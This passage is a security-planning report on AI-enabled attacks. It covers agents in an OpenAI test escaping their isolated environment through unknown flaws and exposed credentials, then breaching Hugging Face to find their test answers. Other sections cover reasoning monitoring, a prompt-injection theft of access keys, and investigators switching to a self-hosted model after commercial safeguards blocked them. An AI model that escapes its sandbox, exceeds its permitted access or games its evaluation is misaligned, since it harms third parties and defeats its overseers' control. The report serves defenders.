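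The models ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They got out through previously unknown flaws in a supporting program. They then used more unknown flaws, and login details that other people had left exposed online, to look for the answers to their test at Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

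According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They also gained administrator-level control of a group of servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. METR, a research institute that reviewed the incident independently, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

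According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort real warnings from the daily noise in its security data, and several signals taken together exposed the intrusion. Much of the attack had happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that the alert for this attack took longer.

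The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events. They used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected.

The investigators first tried leading commercial models, which Fortune identified as Anthropic's, but the provider's safeguards blocked the work. The investigators had to submit real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

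Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted users more access. Other defenders should arrange such access before they need it, and keep a capable open-weight model ready on separate machines. The example developer could use its own model to investigate, unless the intruder might have altered that model.

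OpenAI's side of the incident is at least as useful to a defender, because its staff had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the supporting program. They took it offline, rebuilt it, closed the routes they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

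The leaders handling the July response didn't know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The tools had detected a good deal, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests had connected the warnings. OpenAI says its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it also says it improved its monitoring techniques using lessons from this incident, so they may work less well on an unfamiliar one.

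A gang that tried the same routes would have found the same exposed credentials and slow weekend response, and it might have wanted to cause damage. The case is not evidence about what activists can do.

### A plan for stolen weights

Nobody can get back a stolen copy of a model, so a response plan is most useful in the hours before the thief has the whole file. The example developer's plan has six steps.

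1. **Stop the transfer.** Whoever is on duty may cut the outbound connections from the machines that hold the weights, without asking a manager. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. In 30 minutes, the developer's 16-megabit connection could carry 3.6 gigabytes. Over an unattended weekend of 60 hours, it could carry 432 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the compressed model.
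2. **Move the conversation elsewhere.** The agents at Hugging Face got into the company's staff messaging platform. An intruder who can read the staff chat can follow the response, so the team needs a separate channel and phone numbers on paper.
3. **Save the evidence and measure the loss.** The team copies the logs to a safe place before rebuilding anything. It compares the amount of data that left with the size of the weights, and checks whether the thief also took the decryption key.
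4. **Remove the intruder completely.** The team rebuilds the affected machines and replaces every credential the intruder could have read, including those that show no sign of misuse. On 19 July, agents in another OpenAI test found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to become administrators again.
5. **Tell the people who need to know.** These include the police, both data-centre landlords, affected customers and any regulator with a legal deadline. RAND already expects companies to report severe breaches to the police at SL2.
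6. **Plan for a copy that exists for good.** Somebody has to decide what the thief could do with the model and who could be hurt.

The last step may last months. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer should warn the makers of widely used software so that they can look for flaws before the thief does. The developer should also expect new attacks on its own service, because a thief with a private copy can try thousands of prompt injections unnoticed, then use the successful ones against the version customers have. The developer may have to retrain that version or replace it early.

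A thief may offer to delete the stolen copy for a ransom. The developer cannot verify the deletion, so the offer is worth much less than a key that unlocks encrypted files.

The plan also needs enough people. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of the staff, whichever is larger, so the example developer would need 24. Keeping one of them on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people. The company should rehearse the plan at an inconvenient time, such as a Saturday night, to see whether the person on duty cuts the connection.

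### Sabotage and publicised leaks

That plan would serve the developer badly in some other emergencies.

| | Stolen weights | Sabotage | Publicised leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | Stop the transfer | Find the last clean version | Check whether the documents are genuine |
| What the company can recover | Nothing | Usually most of it, from backups | Not the secret |
| Effect of shutting the service down | Can stop the theft | May be what the attacker wants | None |
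| Easiest mistake | Relaxing once the intruder is out | Restoring a backup that the attacker had already altered | Hunting for the source before answering the claim |

Suppose a hostile activist with inside help alters the model so that it gives customers dangerous advice. The developer has to take the altered version offline. It should then switch to a clean copy at another data centre, because keeping the whole service down would also be a success for the activist. It can identify unaltered copies by checking them against cryptographic hashes of the weights, stored where the attackers couldn't change them. The hashes don't help if the activist poisoned the training data, because the model was already faulty when the developer first saved it. In that case, the developer has to go back to a model trained before the data was poisoned, which may be months old.

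When internal messages leak, the response needs lawyers and managers as well as the security team. There may be no machine to rebuild, and the security team's main job is to find out whether the leak is continuing. Lawyers and managers have to establish whether the messages are real, complete and unaltered. Employees named in the messages need a warning before strangers contact them, and some may need protection at home. If the messages show that the company hid a failed safety test, it should address the failure. The person who released them may be a whistleblower protected by law, so a lawyer should approve any search for the source.

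An attacker may combine these emergencies, for example by stealing the weights and then posting them online. The developer should ask websites to take the file down, because this makes it harder for casual users to find, but should still assume that somebody has kept a copy.

### Sharing what an attack looked like

Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. Neither company had yet realised that OpenAI's models were responsible.

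OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the link between their investigations on 20 July, almost by accident. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI machine and an outside storage account that OpenAI was examining. If they had those details by 17 July, comparing findings that day could have revealed the link three days sooner. In the meantime, on 19 July, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster.

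The useful information was a machine name, an account name and a few credentials. Companies can exchange such details without revealing their designs or their customers' data. The example developer should have a named security contact at other AI companies, at both of its landlords and at its main suppliers, and should agree in advance what each side may do with the information. It should share signs of an attack, but not lists of people who have criticised the industry. Some companies will hold back, partly because sending a warning takes time and embarrasses the sender, while a rival benefits.

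Anyone who finds a flaw in somebody else's software should report it to the maker first, because publishing it before a fix exists would also help criminals. OpenAI reported one of the flaws its agents had used to JFrog, the maker of the supporting program, on 6 July, a day after finding the damage. JFrog could then work on a fix for its other customers, who had no way of knowing they were exposed.

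## How fast non-state attackers are gaining skill

A red team's results go out of date as attackers improve. Attackers have improved quickly since 2025 because AI now does much of the work that used to require a skilled hacker. In 2026, RAND published two studies of this change, four weeks apart, that seem at first to contradict each other.

### The same attacks, with a chatbot and with an agent

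The earlier study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers set hacking challenges for 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, and gave half of them access to AI. The AI tools included leading 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

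The main test consisted of three complete attacks, each a chain of steps to finish. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. The 157 participants were divided by both skill and access to AI, so each group was small, and even an 18-point gap could be partly due to chance.

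AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some basic skills or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work throughout. Safeguards also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times.

In the second study, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The human participants had been given eight hours. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they stepped in only when a program hung.

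The later study used newer models and ran them as agents. A novice using a chatbot has to understand its advice, type in the commands correctly and report back when they fail, whereas an agent runs the commands itself, reads the error messages and tries something else. A novice's inability to tell a good suggestion from a bad one therefore matters much less with an agent. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

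The second study also didn't test novices. The researchers operated the agent themselves, so the study didn't measure how often novices succeed, and some might give up while installing the software. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installation is a barrier but expect it to fall, partly because chatbots can explain the steps.

They also saw one model use the progress another model had made on a target, which saved time and money. An incomplete clean-up after a break-in may therefore make the next attack cheaper, even for a different attacker.

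### Measuring skill in hours of expert work

A single set of challenges can't show a rate of improvement. Researchers estimate that rate using a cyber time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses an 80% success rate. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

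In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the earlier rate and about 94 minutes at the later one.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made a separate estimate using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found that progress had sped up since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also compared its own results with those of METR, which measures the time horizon for software engineering, a related but broader skill.

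| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, trend since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, trend since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The recent estimates are fairly close, considering that the groups used different tasks. AISI's February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out.

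The horizons are harder to compare than the rates because Lyptus measures them at a 50% success rate, which gives longer horizons than AISI's 80%. At 50%, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could do tasks that take an expert about three hours when given two million tokens. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex could do tasks that take 10.5 hours. An attacker can therefore get a much longer horizon from the same model by using more tokens.

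AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both were well above its trend. It couldn't measure how far above because its tests had become too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend.

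For the newest models, the most useful results come from simulated company networks. AISI's The Last Ones has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. In October 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten attack scenarios run by Irregular, an AI security research firm.

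These figures don't measure the rate of break-ins. A sixfold increase in the horizon over a year doesn't make a company six times as likely to lose its weights, because many attacks depend on a mistake that the company may not have made. AISI also warns that its curve describes the past and isn't a forecast.

### What attackers have done with AI

The largest set of real cases comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could contribute and the potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

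The median number of techniques per user stayed at 16, but users moved towards later stages of an attack. They asked for less help with deceptive emails and more with finding accounts inside a network they had apparently already entered. Only 54 of the 832 users used AI to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, which was the strongest sign of a high-risk user. Most still wanted help with preparation, such as writing malicious software.

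Guru and colleagues admit that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also picked accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the percentages don't describe attackers in general.

A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes individual operations that the company chose as its most notable. One of them is the clearest evidence so far about activists. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, took about 140,000 records from a single campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and then built a hidden website where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

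The hacktivist paid nothing for the AI, because the campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys. They also tampered with one victim's backups, presumably to regain access when the victim restored them. None of the targets was an AI developer, but someone who wanted to expose an AI company's staff and internal messages could use the same methods, and would no longer need to recruit a team of hackers.

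In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously extorted hotel-booking businesses used prompt injection to make an AI vendor's testing system reveal its access keys. A follow-on campaign attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted an unreleased Claude model but never reached it. A small AI developer might once have escaped such attacks because it wasn't worth a criminal's time, but attacking one more company now takes very little time.

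Attackers are also moving faster. People whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If an alert went unread over a weekend, the response would come too late to stop an attack this fast.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, found four more groups that had let AI agents make decisions and run commands between May and August 2026. The least skilled had little security knowledge. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026), this attacker gave Claude Code 819 sets of instructions copied from public sources and got into government domains and private organisations. A Russian-speaking group started a seven-stage attack with one command and stole business customers' data from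 an American software company.

The large campaign that took the least effort came to light in October. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's AI agents break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere. According to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, which carries a Reuters report, the hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents had tried more than 1,200 sites since 25 September, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours.

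Fagerland estimated that the AI use cost about $5,000, though TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* points out that this figure doesn't come from a bill. That is about $50 for each successful break-in, or $4 for each site attempted. At that price, an attacker has no reason to choose targets carefully. Nobody knows how much data the hacker took, though, and some of the break-ins were minor. The appliance maker SharkNinja said it had lost control only of a separate product support site.

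Attackers who can break into a system may still be incompetent at the rest of the crime. News Anyway describes JadePuffer, which researchers believe was the first ransomware campaign that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. Its operator kept no decryption keys and gave victims no address for sending payment, so paying could not bring the files back. That makes such an attack worse for victims than one by an ordinary gang, and it makes backups even more important when the attacker is a beginner.

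### How long defenders have to prepare

Anthropic could ban the accounts it caught, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Defenders therefore have some time to prepare between the release of a leading closed model and the release of an open-weight model that hacks about as well.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The low figure comes from short tasks and the high one from simulated networks, where AISI ran fewer tests and is less confident in the result. Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave its estimate of six to seven months in October 2026. NIST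 put GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model released in August, about four months behind leading American systems.

Single tests give a more confusing picture. In one Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, close to Mythos's 14%. But it completed only three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, far fewer than GPT-6 Astra completed in a similar but not identical set. In November, the Israeli firm A Security found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another Chinese open-weight model, confirmed 93% of the flaws planted in the firm's test systems, more than any of five closed models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* lists the closed models' makers as Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the comparison left out Anthropic's models. A Security also ran every model inside its own attack software, which may have suited some models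 better than others.

A defender can use this lag to estimate when criminals will have a new model's hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If an open-weight model takes four to seven months to match its hacking ability, criminals will have that ability without effective safeguards some time between January and April 2027. The example developer should plan for January. Until then, it can use the best closed model available to it to find and fix as many of its own flaws as possible.

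The estimate may be too generous, because some attackers use closed models instead of waiting for an open-weight one. They steal access keys, or get the model to help by claiming their work is an authorised security test, like the groups CrowdStrike described. Developers can make the most advanced hacking features harder to get this way by restricting them to a few approved users.

For other attackers, the estimate may be too short. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told reporters that attackers often pick older models because new ones are expensive. According to AISI's figures, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

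Attackers can start using a capable free model soon after its release. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and by August or September attackers were running it and two DeepSeek models against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). They attacked at least 19 organisations and got into 10, often after typing little more than a web address and a one-line goal. None of the models refused. Unit 42, the research team that found the campaign, thinks with moderate confidence that it was Chinese intelligence gathering. The attackers may therefore have been working for a state, but anyone could have downloaded the models they used.

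### Reasons for doubt

The laboratory results probably overstate what AI can do against a well-defended company. AISI's simulated networks have no staff looking for intruders, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. The simulated attacks also begin with the intruder already inside the network. An agent that tries hundreds of things in an hour may be very conspicuous, and SL3 monitoring might catch it early. Both AISI and Sperisen et al. want future tests to include active defenders.

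The evidence from real attacks also comes mostly from badly defended targets. NDTV quotes Meyers as saying that CrowdStrike's four groups used no new techniques or unknown flaws, and instead exploited common problems that the victims could have fixed. Unit 42 likewise concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks and the range of systems they covered, but not their complexity. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* reports that only about 10% of attacks in the NorForge campaigns succeeded. Installing updates promptly and using strong logins still works against attacks like these.

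That should reassure a company only if it has no neglected systems, and most companies have some. An agent costing $4 a site can look for all of them. A few cases went beyond familiar tricks. Fagerland watched agents find nothing wrong with one large company's main application, then search for related machines and find a subtle flaw in a control panel. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he said, using the slang for beginners who run other people's tools. OpenAI's agents used zero-days on their way into Hugging Face, and the lone hacktivist Anthropic described used a previously undocumented flaw in website software.

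The evidence is also skewed toward careless attackers. CrowdStrike and NorForge could study these attackers because they had left their own control systems open to the internet. Careful groups, which don't do that, may be using AI more effectively, or they may hardly need it. None of the reports gives a total number of attacks, so we can't calculate from them how much more often companies are being breached.

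Some of the sources are security companies, which profit from alarm. These include CrowdStrike, NorForge, A Security and Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42. Unit 42's head of threat intelligence, Sherrod DeGrippo, said that AI gives socially motivated groups the same tools and sophistication as state-sponsored ones, and that people with a grudge against a former employer can now act on it. She was speaking at a briefing on early findings from Palo Alto Networks' AI defence service. Her second claim is easier to believe, because it requires only that an angry individual can now do what an ordinary criminal could do before.

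Reports of misuse embarrass Anthropic, but they also advertise how capable its models are and how well it monitors them. The company can see only what people do with its own products.

Tests by RAND and AISI, which don't sell security products, show the same direction of change as the companies' reports. Lone attackers and small groups can clearly do more than they could in 2025, but it is still largely unknown how much more they can do against a company that watches its systems closely.

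### What this does to RAND's scale

The hacker in the NorForge campaign spent about $5,000 in less than a month, which fits within OC2's limits of $10,000 and several weeks. The French-speaking hacktivist worked alone, using free AI. Anthropic judged that campaigns like the hacktivist's would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier. A group with OC2 resources may therefore now be able to carry out some hacking attacks that RAND's experts expected only from OC3.

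AI has brought OC2 groups closer to OC3 attackers in attacks through software and stolen logins, but much less so in attacks that depend on an insider. It can't supply an employee's badge or years of trust inside a company, and none of the evidence above concerns bribery or getting into a building.

RAND counts any attack that scores above 1 as feasible, so a control can move to a lower security level when attackers improve. For example, if an attack scored 1 for OC2 and 2 for OC3 in 2024, the control against it belonged to SL3. If agents have since raised the OC2 score to 2, that control now belongs to SL2.

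A company can therefore have every control on the 2024 list for SL2 and still not be at SL2 in any useful sense, because the list would no longer stop the attackers the level is meant for. To keep stopping them, the company would have to add controls over time. Anyone who promises a customer "SL2" should state whether they mean the controls on a fixed list or protection against those attackers as they gain skill.

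The example developer's weights are already at SL3, so the more urgent problem is the assets it left at SL2, including customer data and most of its ordinary code and credentials. An opportunist or an activist without inside help, whom the threat profile rated no higher than OC2, could now attack these with hacking skill close to a gang's. The developer should raise both attackers' rows in the profile to OC3 for hacking and leave them unchanged for bribery and physical entry. It can then extend a few SL3 measures to the whole company, starting with faster updates, software that monitors for unusual behaviour around the clock, and continuous attack testing.

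Crime syndicates can use agents too, so the most capable OC3 attackers are probably moving towards OC4, though the evidence for this is thinner. RAND's experts thought only OC4 or OC5 attackers could use eight of the routes to the weights. The developer should first recheck any of these that were out of reach for weaker attackers mainly because they took too much skilled labour, such as finding new flaws in its software. Routes that depend on special hardware or a government's powers can wait.

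If hacking ability doubles about every five months, a yearly review of the threat profile is too slow. The developer already plans to recalculate the value of its weights whenever a strong open-weight model comes out, and it should review the profile's hacking entries on the same day.

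## How much to spend as attackers improve

A security budget that was large enough last year may be too small once attackers become more skilled. How much it should grow depends on whether the company wants to minimize its own total cost or maintain a fixed level of protection for everyone a theft would harm, and these goals lead to very different budgets.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Most economic work on this question starts from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Their model compares the cost of security with the losses it prevents. Let v be the breach probability if the company adds nothing to its present defences, L the loss from a breach, and z the extra spending. S(z, v) is the breach probability that remains after spending z. The company picks the z that makes its total expected cost as small as possible:

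z + S(z, v)L

In the original model, L is the loss multiplied by the chance that anybody attacks. A developer with a valuable AI model can assume that somebody will attack, so here L is the loss itself.

To get an answer, the company has to assume how quickly money reduces risk. One of Gordon and Loeb's two suggestions, in its simplest form, is

S = v/(az + 1)

where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. If a is 0.1 per $1 million, the first $10 million halves the breach probability. The next halving costs $20 million and the one after that $40 million.

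With this function, each extra dollar changes the total cost by 1 − vaL/(az + 1)². The total is lowest where that expression equals zero, which gives (az + 1)² = vaL, and therefore

z = (√(vaL) − 1)/a

At this point the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected loss. If vaL is 1 or less, even the first dollar doesn't pay for itself, and the best amount of extra spending is zero.

### The example developer's budget

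For the example developer, L is $1,000 million. Suppose a is 0.1 per $1 million and attackers' growing skill raises v from 20% to 40% and then to 80% a year. These figures are invented, but they show how the budget changes.

| Breach probability without extra spending | Cheapest budget for the company | Risk that remains | Budget that holds the risk at 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $35 million | 4.5% | $35 million |
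| 40% | $53 million | 6.3% | $79 million |
| 80% | $79 million | 8.9% | $169 million |

As attackers improve, the company spends more and still ends up less safe. When v quadruples, the budget with the lowest total cost a little more than doubles, and the expected cost of the thefts that still happen doubles. Each further halving of the risk costs twice as much as the one before, so the company does best to stop before the risk is back to its earlier level.

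A company that has promised to keep the risk at 4.5% must spend more than the cheapest budget as v rises. Keeping the promise requires az + 1 to rise in proportion to v, whereas under the cheapest budget it rises only with the square root of v. At a v of 80%, keeping the promise costs $89 million more than the cheapest budget and prevents only $45 million more in expected losses, so a company that counted only its own money would break the promise.

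If a promise to stay at SL3 means keeping up with OC3 attackers, and not just following a fixed list of controls, its cost grows faster than the company would otherwise choose. The board should see an estimate of that cost before it agrees.

### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both kinds of function they studied, the best budget is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the loss the company would expect without the extra spending. With the function above, the limit is only 25%, and the example developer's best budgets are between 10% and 17%.

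The 25% limit is a ceiling and a poor target, because the $169 million budget is within it but is more than twice what is best for the company.

The ceiling also depends on several conditions. The company must care only about average costs and give no extra weight to a ruinous loss. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses for this reason, and a company that fears ruin should spend more. Attackers must not change their behaviour in response to the defences. Each extra dollar must also remove no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it, a property called log-convexity. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) reports that two researchers independently proved that the ceiling holds for every function relating spending to risk that has this property. *SECAdvisor* (2023) mentions a published counterexample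 to the general rule.

The assumption most likely to fail at an AI developer is that security has no large fixed costs. An isolated room, for example, gives no protection until it is complete. Gordon and Loeb show that a fixed cost raises the limit by that cost divided by the expected loss, vL, so a $50 million facility would add 12.5 percentage points for a developer with a v of 40% and an L of $1 billion.

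The model also covers only a single period. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) accounts for defences that lose value over time and attacks that come in bursts, as real ones often do. In its simulations, budgets that responded to each attack did better than constant ones. A developer can respond in the same way by keeping part of its budget in reserve. It also has to pay for upkeep. If defences worth $53 million lose a fifth of their value each year, replacing the loss costs about $11 million a year. If new attack methods make half of them obsolete, replacing them costs about $27 million.

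Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to find the probabilities, but the optimal budget is not very sensitive to them. A manager who can't tell whether v is 20% or 80% is uncertain by a factor of four, yet the optimal budget varies only from $35 million to $79 million.

### When defence stops paying

The budget doesn't always rise with the threat. Gordon and Loeb's other function is

S = v^(az + 1)

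When v is close to 1, raising it to a higher power hardly lowers it, so very exposed information is very expensive to protect. The best budget is now ln(avL × ln(1/v))/(a × ln(1/v)), as long as avL × ln(1/v) is more than 1. With the same a and L, the example developer gets these results:

| Breach probability without extra spending | Cheapest budget | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $51 million | 1.4% |
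| 90% | $213 million | 9.5% |
| 97% | $356 million | 33% |
| 99% | Nothing | 99% |

Spending rises steeply to just under the 37% ceiling, then collapses. At 99%, the first extra million dollars would prevent slightly less than a million dollars in expected losses, so the company is better off not spending it.

Gordon and Loeb conclude that managers should normally concentrate on moderately vulnerable information, and should not assume that the most exposed item deserves the most money. Their example is a firm's plan to sell one of its divisions. So many people may know about the plan that even mild protection would cost too much, because the firm would have to watch them all. A research idea that every engineer at an AI company discusses over lunch may also be too expensive to protect.

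Both functions were chosen largely for their simplicity and weren't fitted to real break-ins, so the developer can't know which is closer to the truth for its weights. But it can watch for a warning sign: the red team still gets in every time after a series of expensive improvements. At that point, the developer should consider removing the asset from the exposed system.

### Attackers who count the cost

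A thief who hopes to make money will also compare costs and gains. Ebel and Mitra add such a thief to the Gordon-Loeb model. The thief makes repeated attempts, each costing c, for a prize worth G, and S is now the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The thief gives up once S falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), which is close to c/G when c is small relative to G. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to lower S to that level the price of deterrence.

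Suppose a gang could sell the example developer's weights for $10 million, and each attempt to steal them costs $1 million and has a 40% chance of success if the developer adds no security. With the first function above, deterring the gang costs $32 million. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $100,000, deterrence costs $392 million, which is far above the Gordon-Loeb ceiling but worth paying in this model. If the developer spent nothing, the gang would keep trying and have a 98% chance of getting the weights. Spending half of the $392 million would still leave a 49% chance, because the gang would still find repeated attempts worthwhile.

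Budgets in this model can therefore change abruptly. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, the defender pays for full deterrence until the starting vulnerability reaches about 80%, and spends nothing above that. They also find that a sensible defender may spend nearly as much as the whole potential loss.

Majumdar and Chavan, whose work on rounds of testing appeared earlier, separate finding flaws before a break-in from repairing the damage afterwards. Their attacker stops searching when

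discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (value of access × search speed)/cost of searching

The value of access is what the attacker gains for each day or hour inside. In the main illustration, the right-hand side is 4 and both of the defender's rates start at 1, so half of the attacks succeed. Doubling both rates deters the attacker. But if the cost of searching then halves, the right-hand side becomes 8, the attacks resume, and 29% succeed. Unless repair is very cheap, halving the attacker's costs also halves the highest price for testing at which full deterrence is worthwhile, so a defender may rationally accept some break-ins.

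This model fits attackers who profit from keeping their access, such as someone running up bills on a stolen access key. It fits the theft of weights less well, because a thief who has the whole file no longer needs access.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds that attackers learn to get around whatever defences they meet. His is a contest model, in which the breach probability depends on the relative strength of the two sides:

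breach probability = qh/(qh + (1 − q)(1 + D))

Here q is the probability of a breach before either side uses AI, h is the factor by which AI multiplies the strength of the attack (1 if it adds nothing), and D is the strength AI adds to the defence. If q is 20%, h is 1 and D is 3, the probability of a breach is 5.9%. If the attacker's AI doubles the strength of the attack, the probability rises to 11%. If it also learns to evade half of the defensive AI, D falls to 1.5 and the probability reaches 17%. To get back to 5.9%, the defender would need 4.7 times as much defensive AI as before.

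The more a company has spent on one kind of defence, the more an attacker gains by learning to evade it. A budget set with the Gordon-Loeb model is therefore probably too low if it assumes that spending will stay as effective as it is now.

### Attackers who don't want money

Deterrence of this kind works by making crime unprofitable. Ebel and Mitra assume a rational attacker who seeks gain, and they leave irrational attackers to future work. A hostile activist may be rational and still fall outside the model, because the activist isn't after money.

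For an activist who believes that a company endangers everyone, G may be almost unlimited. That person would then give up only if the success rate were close to zero, and no affordable budget can lower it that far. The threat of punishment is also a weak deterrent, since some activists accept arrest and may even welcome a public trial.

Activists, however, have limited time, money and helpers. If a group can make 20 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, it has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer halves the chance per attempt, that figure falls to just under 10%. Spending on security still reduces the risk gradually, though no amount of it stops the attacks. The greater danger is that AI reduces the time, money and help each attempt takes. With 200 attempts at 1% each, the group's chance of success would rise to 87%.

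The Gordon-Loeb model may fit the threat from activists better than its successors do. It treats the threat as fixed, which critics consider a flaw, but a company's security spending may not change how determined a committed activist is.

Bono argues that good detection pushes attackers with a great deal at stake, such as states, towards simpler and less powerful methods rather than driving them away. Activists might likewise switch from network attacks to physical ones. A developer that strengthens its computers against activists should therefore check its guards, locks and home security for executives in the same budget round.

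### When both sides invest more

Whether bigger defence budgets offset better attackers may depend on how much both sides already invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarises a 2019 result by Garfinkel and Dafoe for computer security. Further investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when both invest little, and the defender when both already invest a lot.

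Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search independently and each find the same share of them. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

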